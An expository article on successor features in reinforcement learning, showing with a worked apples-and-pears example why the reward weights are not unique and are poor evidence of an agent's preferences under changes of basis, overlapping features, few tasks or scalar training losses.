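# Successor features and an agent's values: non-unique factorizations, the limits of the feature span, and dependence on the policy

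## How successor features split a value function into predictions and weights

Successor features express an agent's value estimates as the product of two vectors. One vector contains predictions of how much of each kind of thing the agent will encounter if it keeps behaving in a certain way. The other contains weights, which are the rewards for one unit of each kind of thing. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its inventors meant it to help agents switch quickly between tasks. Because the weights look like a list of what the agent cares about, several researchers have also described them as preferences. How well that description holds is largely a mathematical question that depends on a few definitions.

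### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and it receives a reward r(s,a), which is a single number. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

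Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 is worth 1.8 after one step and 1.62 after two. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, illustrates this with a short corridor that has a goal at one end. At γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every move has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't show the agent which way to go. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value.

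The Q-function combines these ingredients. Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and E is the average over all outcomes that chance and the policy could produce. The first action need not be one that π would choose, which makes the Q-function useful for comparing actions.

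The running example is a small world with apples and pears. The agent starts in a hall, where its only action is to walk to an orchard. There it picks either an apple or a pear, and the episode ends. Walking gives no reward, picking an apple gives 2, and picking a pear gives 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose the policy is always to pick the apple. Picking ends the episode, so Q(orchard, apple) = 2 and Q(orchard, pear) = 1. Walking gives no immediate reward but leads to an apple one step later, so Q(hall, walk) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

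That last calculation used the value of the next step instead of adding up the whole future, and it works in general. Write P^π for the operation of averaging over the next state and the next action, with the world supplying the state and the policy supplying the action:

(P^π Q)(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), summed over all s′ and a′

The Q-function then satisfies the Bellman equation, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, derive directly from the definitions above:

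Q = r + γP^π Q

### The derivation

The split needs one assumption, about rewards. Let φ(s,a) be a vector of base features describing what a single step yields, and let w be a vector of reward weights. The assumption is that the reward is their inner product, meaning that one multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w

In the orchard world, the two features count apples and pears. Walking has the features (0,0), picking an apple has (1,0), and picking a pear has (0,1). With w = (2,1), the dot products of these features with w are 0, 2 and 1, which are the correct rewards.

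Substituting φ·w for each reward in the definition of the Q-function gives:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + … ]

The same w multiplies every term, and it does not vary with chance, so it can move outside the average:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]·w = ψ^π(s,a)·w

The successor features ψ^π(s,a) are a vector giving the expected discounted sum of future base features under π. Each entry is a value function with one base feature as the reward. The vector therefore satisfies the Bellman equation ψ = φ + γP^π ψ, and an agent can learn it with existing methods for learning value functions.

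Under the apple-picking policy, the successor features of walking are (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The agent expects one apple, discounted to 0.9, and no pears. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.9 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1.8, the same number as before.

| State and action | φ | r = φ·w | ψ | Q = ψ·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall, walk | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| orchard, pick apple | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
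| orchard, pick pear | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Some authors let the features also depend on the next state, written φ(s,a,s′). Averaging these features over next states, as Murphy does for rewards, gives φ(s,a). The weights don't change because averaging is linear.

### Where the idea came from

The older half of the idea is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan argued that an agent should treat two states as alike to the extent that similar states follow them. In the usual modern definition, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) also adopts, the successor representation of a state lists the expected discounted number of future visits to every state. In the orchard world, we can easily compute something close to it by counting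 state–action pairs instead of states. Starting with a walk from the hall, the apple-picking policy yields one walk, 0.9 discounted apple-pickings and no pear-pickings, or (1, 0.9, 0). The matching weights are the three rewards, (0, 2, 1), and the dot product is again 1.8.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count of visits with arbitrary features. This made the method usable in continuous worlds, where no agent visits exactly the same state twice, and allowed a neural network to learn the features from data. They were interested in transfer, the reuse of what an agent has learned on one task for another. If only the reward changes between tasks, and every reward is a weighted sum of the same features, an agent that has stored ψ for some policy can evaluate that policy on a new task with one inner product. If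 the weights in the orchard world change to (1, 3), the value of walking and then picking an apple becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, with no further learning.

The same paper introduced generalized policy improvement, a rule for choosing actions when the agent has several stored policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from any starting state. If the values are off by at most ε, it can fall short of any stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9.

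Barreto and colleagues tested the combination in a simulated building of four rooms, where an agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The objects came in three classes, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that also reused old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning a Q-function. Some of the agents with successor features were given features that predicted the rewards perfectly, while others learned their features from the first 20 tasks. The learned features worked at least as well and seemed to reach good performance sooner. This is good for transfer, but it makes the weights harder to interpret as tastes, because a weight on a learned feature that is active almost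 everywhere lacks the plain meaning of a weight on a feature that counts apples.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

So far the calculation has gone from rewards to values. It also goes the other way. Moving one term of each Bellman equation across gives:

r = Q − γP^π Q  and  φ = ψ − γP^π ψ

For walking in the hall, the Q-value is 1.8 and the value of the next step is 2, so the reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, which is correct. The same subtraction with the successor features gives the features of the step itself, (0.9, 0) − 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0, 0).

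The backward calculation loses no information, because reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one for a fixed policy. Belomestny and colleagues prove this for finite worlds. If two Q-functions came from the same reward, their difference x would satisfy x = γP^π x. But P^π takes averages, so it cannot increase the size of the largest entry of x, and multiplying by γ then shrinks the result. The two sides can therefore be equal only if x is zero, which means the two Q-functions are the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on the same fact for bounded rewards in worlds with a continuum of states. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, prove a version for agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably.

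Recovering a reward from values also takes little computation. It takes one step, whereas finding the best achievable values for a given reward requires solving a whole learning problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) exploits this difference.

The calculation requires knowing the policy, the discount factor and how the world works. Suppose an observer has the correct Q-values from the table but wrongly believes that the agent picks pears. They would compute a reward for walking of 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and conclude that the agent enjoys the walk.

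Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, treat the rewards as known and solve the same equation for the dynamics instead, to separate what an agent understands of the world from what it values. A single Q-function often isn't enough to determine the dynamics. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, two squares equally far from the goal have the same value, so you can't tell from the values alone which of the two an action leads to. The dynamics can be determined from agents trained on enough different goals.

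### Weights as tastes

Successor features seem to make a similar separation without extra work, with the agent's understanding in ψ and its values in w. Barreto and colleagues suggested this when explaining why one would want to vary the weights. An animal wants food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty, and they wrote that one way to model this is to suppose that w "reflects the taste of the agent" at a given moment. In the orchard world, an agent with the weights (2,1) would like apples twice as much as pears.

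Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, view each weight as a "preference" towards one feature and use "preference vector" and "task" interchangeably. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate the idea of weights as preferences with a commute to work. One route has length 4 and passes a café whose coffee rates 3 and whose food rates 5. An agent that puts a weight of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food values the route at −6 + 3 = −3. When the agent is hungry, its weight on food rises to 1 and the route's value rises to 2. The route's features are the same in both cases, so it is natural to say that the agent's preferences have changed.

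In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) infer such weights from behaviour and interpret their direction and length separately. The direction of w indicates the agent's goal, and its length can capture how greedily the agent pursues it. They assume an agent that picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values. In the orchard, such an agent with the weights (2,1) picks the apple about 73% of the time. Doubling the weights to (4,2) keeps the apple's weight at twice the pear's but raises the figure to about 88%.

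The original paper does not tie w to tastes as closely as these later uses might suggest. Alongside the hungry animal, Barreto and colleagues described a producer whose goods stay the same while their prices fluctuate, so that w is a list of market prices. They added that a weight might indicate a feature's availability as well as its desirability. Because the algebra is the same in each case, a vector that fits the equation Q = ψ·w could represent tastes, prices or facts about supply, and calling it a taste requires further argument.

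Even where the setting does favour tastes, the split has three limits. First, it is not unique. For a known policy, the Q-function fixes the reward but not how the reward divides into φ and w. The value 1.8, for example, has already appeared both as (0.9, 0)·(2, 1) and as (1, 0.9, 0)·(0, 2, 1). Second, the split can only express preferences about what the features measure, so features that count only apples and pears cannot represent an agent's dislike of walking. Third, the predictions depend on the policy. The prediction (0.9, 0) has no pears in it because the policy never picks one, yet an agent whose weights had shifted to (1, 3) would do better to stop picking apples.

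## How a change of basis alters the weights and leaves every value the same

Two different pairs of successor features and weights have already given the value of 1.8 for walking in the orchard world. Infinitely many other pairs give the same number, even with only two features. A change of basis produces such pairs by replacing the features with an invertible linear mixture of them and adjusting the weights to compensate, which leaves every reward and Q-value the same. This is a problem for anyone who reads the weights as tastes, because the adjusted weights can differ from the originals in almost every respect.

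### Why the values stay the same

Let A be a square matrix with an inverse A⁻¹, so that multiplying by A loses no information. Its transpose Aᵀ has the rows of A as columns, and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of that transpose. The change of basis is:

φ′ = Aφ,  ψ′ = Aψ,  w′ = A⁻ᵀw

The inner product φ·w is the matrix product φᵀw, so the new features and weights give the reward

φ′·w′ = (Aφ)ᵀA⁻ᵀw = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φᵀw = φ·w

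The two matrices in the middle cancel. Replacing φ with ψ in the same line gives ψ′·w′ = ψ·w, so the Q-values don't change either.

One thing is left to check. The vector ψ′ has the right product with w′, but it should also be a correct prediction of the new features. Multiplying the Bellman equation ψ = φ + γP^πψ by A gives:

Aψ = Aφ + γA(P^πψ) = Aφ + γP^π(Aψ)

The last step swaps A and P^π. This is valid because P^π averages over next states and actions while A takes linear combinations of the vector's entries, and the two can be applied in either order. Hence ψ′ = φ′ + γP^πψ′. This equation has only one solution for a given policy, so ψ′ is the vector of successor features for φ′.

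The argument does not depend on π, so the same matrix A works for every policy. An agent with a library of stored policies could convert them all with A, and someone watching it choose by its Q-values could not tell whether it had.

### Apples and pears in other bases

The matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves an apple's features at (1, 0) and changes a pear's from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The first feature now counts fruit of either kind, and the second still counts pears. The inverse transpose of A has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the weights (2, 1) become (2, −1).

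| | Apples and pears | Fruit and pears | Product with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights w | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | |
| φ, pick apple | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| φ, pick pear | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| ψ, walk, then pick the apple | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| ψ, walk, then pick the pear | (0, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 |

A pear still earns a reward of 1, and the agent would still take a pear over nothing, though somebody who saw only the new weights might conclude that it dislikes pears. The −1 is a pear's reward minus an apple's, so replacing an apple with a pear lowers the reward by 1 while the total number of fruits stays the same.

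The second feature counts pears in both bases. Its weight changed sign only because another feature changed. Interpreting a feature's weight therefore requires knowing what all the features measure. Regression coefficients behave the same way when the analyst swaps one explanatory variable for another.

A different matrix makes the weight on the number of pears zero. If its rows are (2, 1) and (0, 1), an apple has the features (2, 0), a pear has (1, 1), and the weights become (1, 0). The second feature still counts pears, and although its weight is now zero, the agent values pears as much as before. This is because the first feature is twice the number of apples plus the number of pears, which is the reward itself. The features now contain all the information about what the agent values, and the weights only select the first feature. In the original paper, Barreto and colleagues argued that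 writing the reward as φ·w is not restrictive because one of the features could always be the reward.

Even a change of units can make the weights a misleading guide to what an agent prefers. Suppose the agent's reward is 2 for each apple and 1 for each pear. If the first feature counts half-apples and the second counts crates of five pears, the weights are 1 and 5. The second weight is five times the first, although the agent likes an apple twice as much as a pear.

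A change of basis can turn any nonzero weight vector w into any other nonzero vector v of the same dimension. Both w and v can be extended to bases of the space, each as the first vector of its basis. An invertible matrix B maps the first basis to the second in order, so Bw = v. Setting A = B⁻ᵀ gives A⁻ᵀw = Bw = v. The zero vector always stays zero. A single weight vector reported without a description of its features therefore shows only whether the agent cares about anything the features measure.

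Several weight vectors for the same features contain more information than one does, because a change of basis converts them all with the same matrix. This preserves sums and multiples, so if one task's weights are the sum of two others', that remains true in every basis. It also preserves whether two weight vectors are equal. Whether an agent's tastes have changed between morning and evening therefore doesn't depend on the basis, although the description of the change does.

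A change of basis affects the proposal by Filos and colleagues to read the direction of w as the agent's goal and its length as how greedily the agent pursues it. The change turns (2, 1) into (2, −1) and (4, 2) into (4, −2). The second vector is twice as long as the first in both bases, so one can compare the lengths of vectors that point the same way. But the direction depends on the basis, and so does any comparison of lengths between different directions. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally long, but their counterparts (2, −1) and (1, 1) are not.

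### Rewards as features

Researchers change the basis when it is convenient. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent can avoid having to discover good features by using the rewards of a few base tasks as its features. If W is a matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of the base tasks, the rewards of those tasks are Wφ. If W has as many linearly independent rows as there are features in φ, one can recover φ from these rewards, so they can express any task that φ can.

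With the tasks (2, 1) and (1, 2) as base tasks, an apple has the features (2, 1) and a pear has (1, 2). The weights of the two base tasks become (1, 0) and (0, 1). An agent that wants apples and is indifferent to pears has the original weights (1, 0). In the new basis, its weights are (2/3, −1/3). The negative weight cancels the reward for pears that comes with the first base task and does not represent a dislike.

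Each entry of the successor features is then an ordinary Q-function for one of the base tasks, which makes the method easier to combine with neural networks. In tests in a three-dimensional environment that the agent saw through first-person images, the method produced very good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately. This basis is an improvement for an engineer, although its weights describe a task only by comparison with other tasks.

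The original paper had already used something similar for a simulated robot arm. There were 12 target positions, and each feature measured how close the tip of the arm was to one of them. Each task's weight vector had a single 1 and eleven 0s. Any two of these vectors are at right angles and √2 apart, however close the two targets are.

### Distances between tasks

The similarity between two agents' weight vectors depends on the choice of features, so it is not a reliable measure of how similar their tastes are. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the tasks (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 4/5 = 0.8. When the features count fruit and pears, the same two tasks have weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the similarity falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32.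 The distance between the vectors rises from √2 to √5.

This affects one of the main theoretical results about successor features. Theorem 2 in the original paper concerns an agent that has stored optimal policies for several tasks j and faces a new task i. The agent acts by generalized policy improvement, and the theorem limits how far its Q-values can fall short of the best possible ones:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε)

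Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the distance between two weight vectors, and ε is the largest error in the stored values. The theorem formalizes the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one.

The proof has two steps that do not depend on the basis and one that does. Generalized policy improvement guarantees that the agent does at least as well as any stored policy, apart from the error term. Let δ be the largest difference between the rewards of tasks i and j for any state and action. The best achievable values on the two tasks differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and the stored policy's values differ by at most the same amount. Adding the two bounds shows that the old policy's value on the new task is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best achievable value.

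The weights enter only after this, when the difference in rewards is written as φ·(w_i − w_j). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this inner product is at most the length of φ times the length of w_i − w_j. A change of basis can change that product of lengths, even though it leaves the inner product the same.

In the orchard world with γ = 0.9 and no errors, the bound's leading factor is 20. When the features count apples and pears, φ_max is 1 and the bound is 20 × √2, or about 28. Counting fruit and pears instead raises φ_max to √2 and the bound to 20 × √2 × √5, or about 63. Replacing the first row of the matrix by (1, 10) raises the bound to about 2,220. Other bases bring it arbitrarily close to 20. The rewards alone give a bound of 20, because the two tasks' rewards differ by at most 1.

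The theorem is true in all of these bases, but its bound on the loss for the same agent and the same tasks varies by a factor of more than 100. None of these bounds is close to the actual loss, which is zero. An agent that has stored only the apple-picking policy and is now given the weights (1, 2) compares a value of 1 for the apple with 2 for the pear and picks the pear.

Barreto and colleagues noted that the link between distance and performance "depends on the specific set of features φ used" and asked how to choose features so that nearby tasks have similar policies. To save memory, they also suggested storing a new policy only if its weights are further than some threshold from all the stored ones. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an agent has stored a policy for task (2, 1). If its features count apples and pears, it would not store a policy for (1, 2), because the distance is about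 1.4. If the features count fruit and pears instead, the distance between the same two tasks is about 2.2, so the agent would store the new policy.

A change of basis can even change which solved task is nearest. Suppose the agent has also solved the task (3, 4). In the original basis, (1, 2) is closer to (2, 1) than to (3, 4). In the basis of fruit and pears, (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (3, 4) becomes (3, 1). The distance between them is 2, and (3, 4) is now the closer task. Here the nearest task in the second basis happens to be the more useful one, because the best policy for both (1, 2) and (3, 4) is to pick the pear.

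A rule based on rewards avoids the problem. Barreto and colleagues (2018) proved a version of the theorem that replaces φ_max times the distance between two tasks' weights with the largest difference between their rewards. This version also has a term for rewards outside the span of the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) also uses distances between reward functions to extend the guarantee to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

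*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older form, however. It extends Theorem 2 to tasks that differ in their dynamics (how the world responds to actions) as well as their rewards. The extended bound contains φ_max and the distance between weight vectors, and its new terms also contain the lengths of the weight vectors. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues use a second set of weights for the dynamics. They note that the features can absorb any rescaling of these weights, which is also true of the reward weights.

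### What a change of basis cannot alter

Signs, zeros, sizes and angles of the weights all depend on the basis, and so does the meaning of each coordinate. The following do not:

- **The rewards of actual events.** An apple earns 2 and a pear earns 1 in every basis.
- **The Q-values under every policy.** The ranking of actions therefore stays the same, and so do the choices under generalized policy improvement. The partly random agent that Filos and colleagues assume still picks the apple about 73% of the time.
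- **The span.** If a reward function is φ·u for some weights u, it is also φ′·(A⁻ᵀu), so the new features can express exactly the same reward functions as the old ones.
- **The inner product of two weight vectors, if one weights it by the covariance of the features.**

The last item gives a way to compare tasks without depending on the basis. Choose a distribution over states and actions, for example the one in a dataset, and let C = E[φφᵀ] be the matrix of average products of the features. (Statisticians usually subtract the means first, but papers on successor features often call this matrix the covariance anyway.) The weighted inner product of u and v is uᵀCv. After a change of basis the new matrix is C′ = E[Aφ(Aφ)ᵀ] = ACAᵀ, so:

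u′ᵀC′v′ = (uᵀA⁻¹)(ACAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀCv

The inner product uᵀCv is the same in every basis because it equals E[(φ·u)(φ·v)], the average product of the two tasks' rewards, and the rewards don't depend on the basis. The corresponding distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two reward functions.

Suppose half the data are apple-pickings and half are pear-pickings. In the basis of apples and pears, C has 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the basis of fruit and pears, its rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). In both bases, the weighted inner product of the two tasks is 2 and each task's weighted squared length is 2.5, so the cosine similarity is 0.8.

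| Tasks (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Apples and pears | Fruit and pears |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary cosine similarity | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| ordinary distance | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| bound from Theorem 2 | 28 | 63 |
| bound from the largest reward difference | 20 | 20 |
| cosine similarity weighted by C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| distance weighted by C | 1 | 1 |

However, the weighted cosine similarity depends on the data. If 90% of the events are apple-pickings, the similarity of the same two tasks rises to about 0.91, and if all of them are, it is 1. If the data contain no pears, the measure cannot distinguish two agents that disagree only about pears. But a distribution of events is easier to defend than a choice of basis, because one can observe and state it.

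*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) makes the general point that the Q-functions and policies that successor features recover "only depend on the linear span of the features". This includes the usual case, where the weights for a new task come from fitting the rewards by least squares. Least squares finds the function in the span that is closest to the rewards. The span is the same in every basis, so the closest function is too, and only its coordinates, the weights, differ. With the data above, least squares gives (2, 1) for one set of features and (2, −1) for the other.

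Ollivier then uses this freedom to replace φ by C^(−1/2)φ, which simplifies the mathematics by turning C into the identity matrix. In this basis, the ordinary inner product of two weight vectors equals the average product of their rewards. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) use a similar convention for a related method that learns two sets of vectors, F and B. Only the product of F and B matters, so one could scale F up and B down indefinitely, and they add a training penalty to prevent this. The convention still allows rotations of the features, which can turn the weights (2, 1) into (√5, 0), so single coordinates have no meaning without further constraints.

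### Different features in the four-room experiment

The four-room experiment by Barreto and colleagues, in which learned features worked at least as well as given ones, shows this freedom in practice. The rooms contained 12 objects in three classes. The agent could move up, down, left or right, with a little random noise, and picked up an object by passing over it. Reaching the goal always earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The reward for each class of object was a random number between −1 and 1, which the researchers redrew for every task. The discount factor was 0.95.

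One version of the agent received four features, one for each of the three classes of object and one for the goal. Each feature was 1 when the agent was on an object of that class, or on the goal, and 0 otherwise. The correct weights were therefore the rewards for the three classes and the goal, which is about as close as successor features can get to a list of the agent's preferences.

For the versions that learned their features, an ordinary Q-learning agent first collected data on 20 tasks. The researchers kept every step with a nonzero reward and a quarter of the rest, then trained a small neural network to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks from one shared set of features. The weights on these features could fit the rewards, but no single weight had to correspond to a class of object.

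The researchers suggested that the agents with learned features seemed to improve faster because those features were active over most of the building. The given features are zero on nearly every step, so they rarely provide anything to learn from, whereas a feature active everywhere provides a constant signal.

This difference in speed doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns exact values, not how an agent learns them. After each step, the agents adjusted their weights by a multiple of the prediction error times the feature vector, and the effect of this update depends on the basis. Suppose an agent in the orchard starts with weights of zero and picks a pear. The prediction error is 1, and the agent adds 0.1 times the error times the feature vector to its weights. If its features count apples and pears, its weights are now (0, 0.1) and it still predicts a reward of 0 for an apple. If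 they count fruit and pears, its weights are (0.1, 0.1) and it predicts 0.1 for an apple, which it has never tried. Both agents converge on the correct rewards if they try both fruits often enough.

A further test helps explain why such different features could work equally well. With generalized policy improvement, the agent with successor features stayed ahead of the rival method that also reused old policies. When the researchers switched it off, the agent still started out ahead but ended up at the same level. Much of the advantage therefore came from comparing Q-values across stored policies, which doesn't depend on what the individual features mean.

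The features did affect performance in other ways. Adding 15 worthless objects in six new classes increased the number of features from four to ten. Without noise, the span still contained all the correct rewards, and the correct weights for the extra features were zero, but performance fell somewhat because the agent had more to learn. Some runs added random noise to every feature, which also reduced performance. Both declines were gradual.

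The learned features were not an exact change of basis from the given ones. On a step where the agent touches nothing, all four given features are 0, so multiplying them by any matrix A gives only zeros. The learned features were positive even on those steps, because the network passed each one through a sigmoid, whose output always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The features, and hence the weights, could therefore differ from the given ones by more than a change of basis and still fit the rewards closely enough for the agent to act well.

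## When training leaves even more freedom than a change of basis

A change of basis is the only freedom left when the features are linearly independent, the tasks vary enough and training fits every entry of the successor features ψ. Learned agents often don't meet all three conditions. Different weights on the same features can then describe the same rewards, or the entries of ψ can stop predicting future features. In either case, the agent's choices on its own task can stay the same.

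### Overlapping features

Suppose the orchard world has a third feature that counts fruit of any kind. An apple now has the features (1, 0, 1) and a pear has (0, 1, 1). The third feature is the sum of the other two, so the features are linearly dependent, and several weight vectors give identical rewards:

| Weights | Reward for an apple | Reward for a pear | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 |
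| (1, 0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| (0, −1, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 5 |

Someone who read these weights as tastes would conclude from the first row that the agent likes pears, from the second that it is indifferent to them, and from the third that it dislikes them. The Q-values can't show which reading is right, because the successor features are sums of base features and contain the same overlap. Walking has ψ = (0.9, 0, 0.9) and a value of 1.8 in all three cases.

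The vector (1, 1, −1) has an inner product of zero with the features of every event, so adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves every reward unchanged. After a change of basis, one could still compare an agent's weights in the morning and the evening to see whether its values had changed. This comparison is unreliable when the features are linearly dependent, because the weights could go from (2, 1, 0) to (0, −1, 2) without the agent valuing anything differently.

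A common choice among the solutions is the shortest vector. Every solution has the form (2 − t, 1 − t, t), with squared length 3t² − 6t + 5. This is smallest at t = 1, which gives (1, 0, 1). The pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the matrix inverse that also exists when features are dependent, gives this same solution. Touati and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse during training to compute the weights for reaching a randomly chosen state.

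Choosing the shortest weight vector is a convention, and the result depends on the units of the features. If the third feature counts fruit in pairs, a single fruit adds only 0.5 to it, and the shortest solution becomes (1.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on pears rises from 0 to 0.5, although the agent and its rewards have not changed.

Gradient descent on the reward error gives similarly arbitrary weights. Each update adds a multiple of some event's feature vector to the weights, so no update can change the weights' component along (1, 1, −1). Training from zero ends at (1, 0, 1), whereas training from (1, 1, −1) ends at (2, 1, 0), so the agent's apparent attitude to pears depends on its initialization.

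Learned features can overlap heavily. Touati and colleagues trained 100 features for a simulated maze with each of ten methods and computed the eigenvalues of C = E[φφᵀ]. Each eigenvalue is the average square of one combination of the features, so a value near zero means that the combination is almost always close to zero. With five of the methods, only 15% to 38% of the eigenvalues exceeded 0.0001. Moving the weights by one unit along any of the directions with smaller eigenvalues changes the rewards by at most 0.01 (root mean square). Touati and colleagues explain that the agent's two position coordinates already contained nearly everything those methods needed for their training objectives. With the other five methods, all 100 eigenvalues exceeded 0.0001.

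### Too few tasks

Independent features don't narrow the choice of ψ much if the agent has only one task. For any ψ, the equation φ = ψ − γP^πψ gives matching base features. Given a single Q-function and its policy, the entries of ψ can therefore be any functions, as long as some weighted sum of them equals Q.

Take the policy of picking the apple, with Q-values of 1.8 for walking, 2 for the apple and 1 for the pear. Let the first entry of ψ be 1 everywhere, let the second be whatever remains, and set both weights to 1:

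| Action | ψ | φ = ψ − γP^πψ | r = φ·(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, 0.8) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 |
| pick apple | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| pick pear | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

These are correct successor features of the base features beside them, and the rewards are right. But no change of basis can turn the features that count apples and pears into these base features, because walking has the counting features (0, 0), and a change of basis would leave them at (0, 0).

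The extreme case uses a single feature, with ψ = Q, w = 1 and φ = r. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that this decomposition exists for any single reward function. The weight is therefore 1 whether the agent loves apples or hates them.

More tasks reduce the freedom. Suppose an observer knows the rewards of several tasks and lists them in a matrix R, with a row for each state–action pair and a column for each task. Then R = ΦW, where the rows of Φ are feature vectors and the columns of W are the tasks' weights. Assume the d features are linearly independent.

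If the weight vectors span all d dimensions, R has rank d, so its columns span a d-dimensional space. Let R = Φ′W′ be any other factorization with d features. Every column of R is a weighted sum of the d columns of Φ′, so those d columns must be independent and span the same space as the columns of R. The same is true of the columns of Φ. Each new feature is therefore a weighted sum of the old ones and vice versa, so the two sets of features differ only by a change of basis.

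If the tasks' weight vectors span fewer than d dimensions, some nonzero vector u is orthogonal to all of them. Any multiple of u can then be added to the features of any state and action without changing the rewards in any of these tasks. For example, the weight vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) are both orthogonal to (1, −2), so changing the features of walking from (0, 0) to (1, −2) leaves its reward at 0 in both tasks. In a new task with weights (1, 2), however, the same change would lower the reward for walking from 0 to −3.

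Training therefore needs at least d tasks with linearly independent weights to reduce the freedom to a change of basis. The argument also works for Q-functions if the observer knows the policy behind each Q-function and can convert the Q-function to rewards. But it assumes an exact fit. The tasks (2, 1) and (2, 1.01) are linearly independent, but the same change to the features of walking alters the second task's reward by only 0.02, which a little noise could hide.

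### Training only the product

So far ψ has always been a correct prediction of some set of features. Some training methods don't guarantee even this. Many recent agents use one network for all tasks. The network receives the task's weights as an input, usually written z, and outputs ψ(s,a,z), an estimate of the successor features of the policy that is best for z. The standard loss, the quantity that training minimizes, compares whole vectors:

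‖ψ(s,a,z) − φ(s,a) − γψ̄(s′,a′,z)‖²

Here a′ is the policy's next action, and ψ̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network that training treats as fixed. Touati and colleagues instead take the inner product with z first:

(ψ(s,a,z)·z − φ(s,a)·z − γψ̄(s′,a′,z)·z)²

They use the scalar loss because the agent chooses actions by ψ(s,a,z)·z alone. The vector loss also trains each policy's values on every other task, which the agent never uses. They report that the scalar loss improved performance. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen train successor features with the same scalar loss in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023).

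This loss leaves ψ free in every direction orthogonal to z. For z = (2, 1), the correct successor features of picking an apple are (1, 0). Adding (1, −2) gives (2, −2), and the value is still 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. The loss doesn't change either, because it depends on ψ only through its product with z. But (2, −2) no longer counts future fruit, since picking one apple can't yield two apples and minus two pears. Unlike in a change of basis, no adjustment of the weights compensates for the change, so with the weights (1, 2) the vector gives a value of −2 instead of 1.

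Training on many tasks doesn't remove this freedom. The vector (z₂, −z₁) is orthogonal to z = (z₁, z₂) for every z and varies smoothly with z, so a network could add it to every output without changing the loss.

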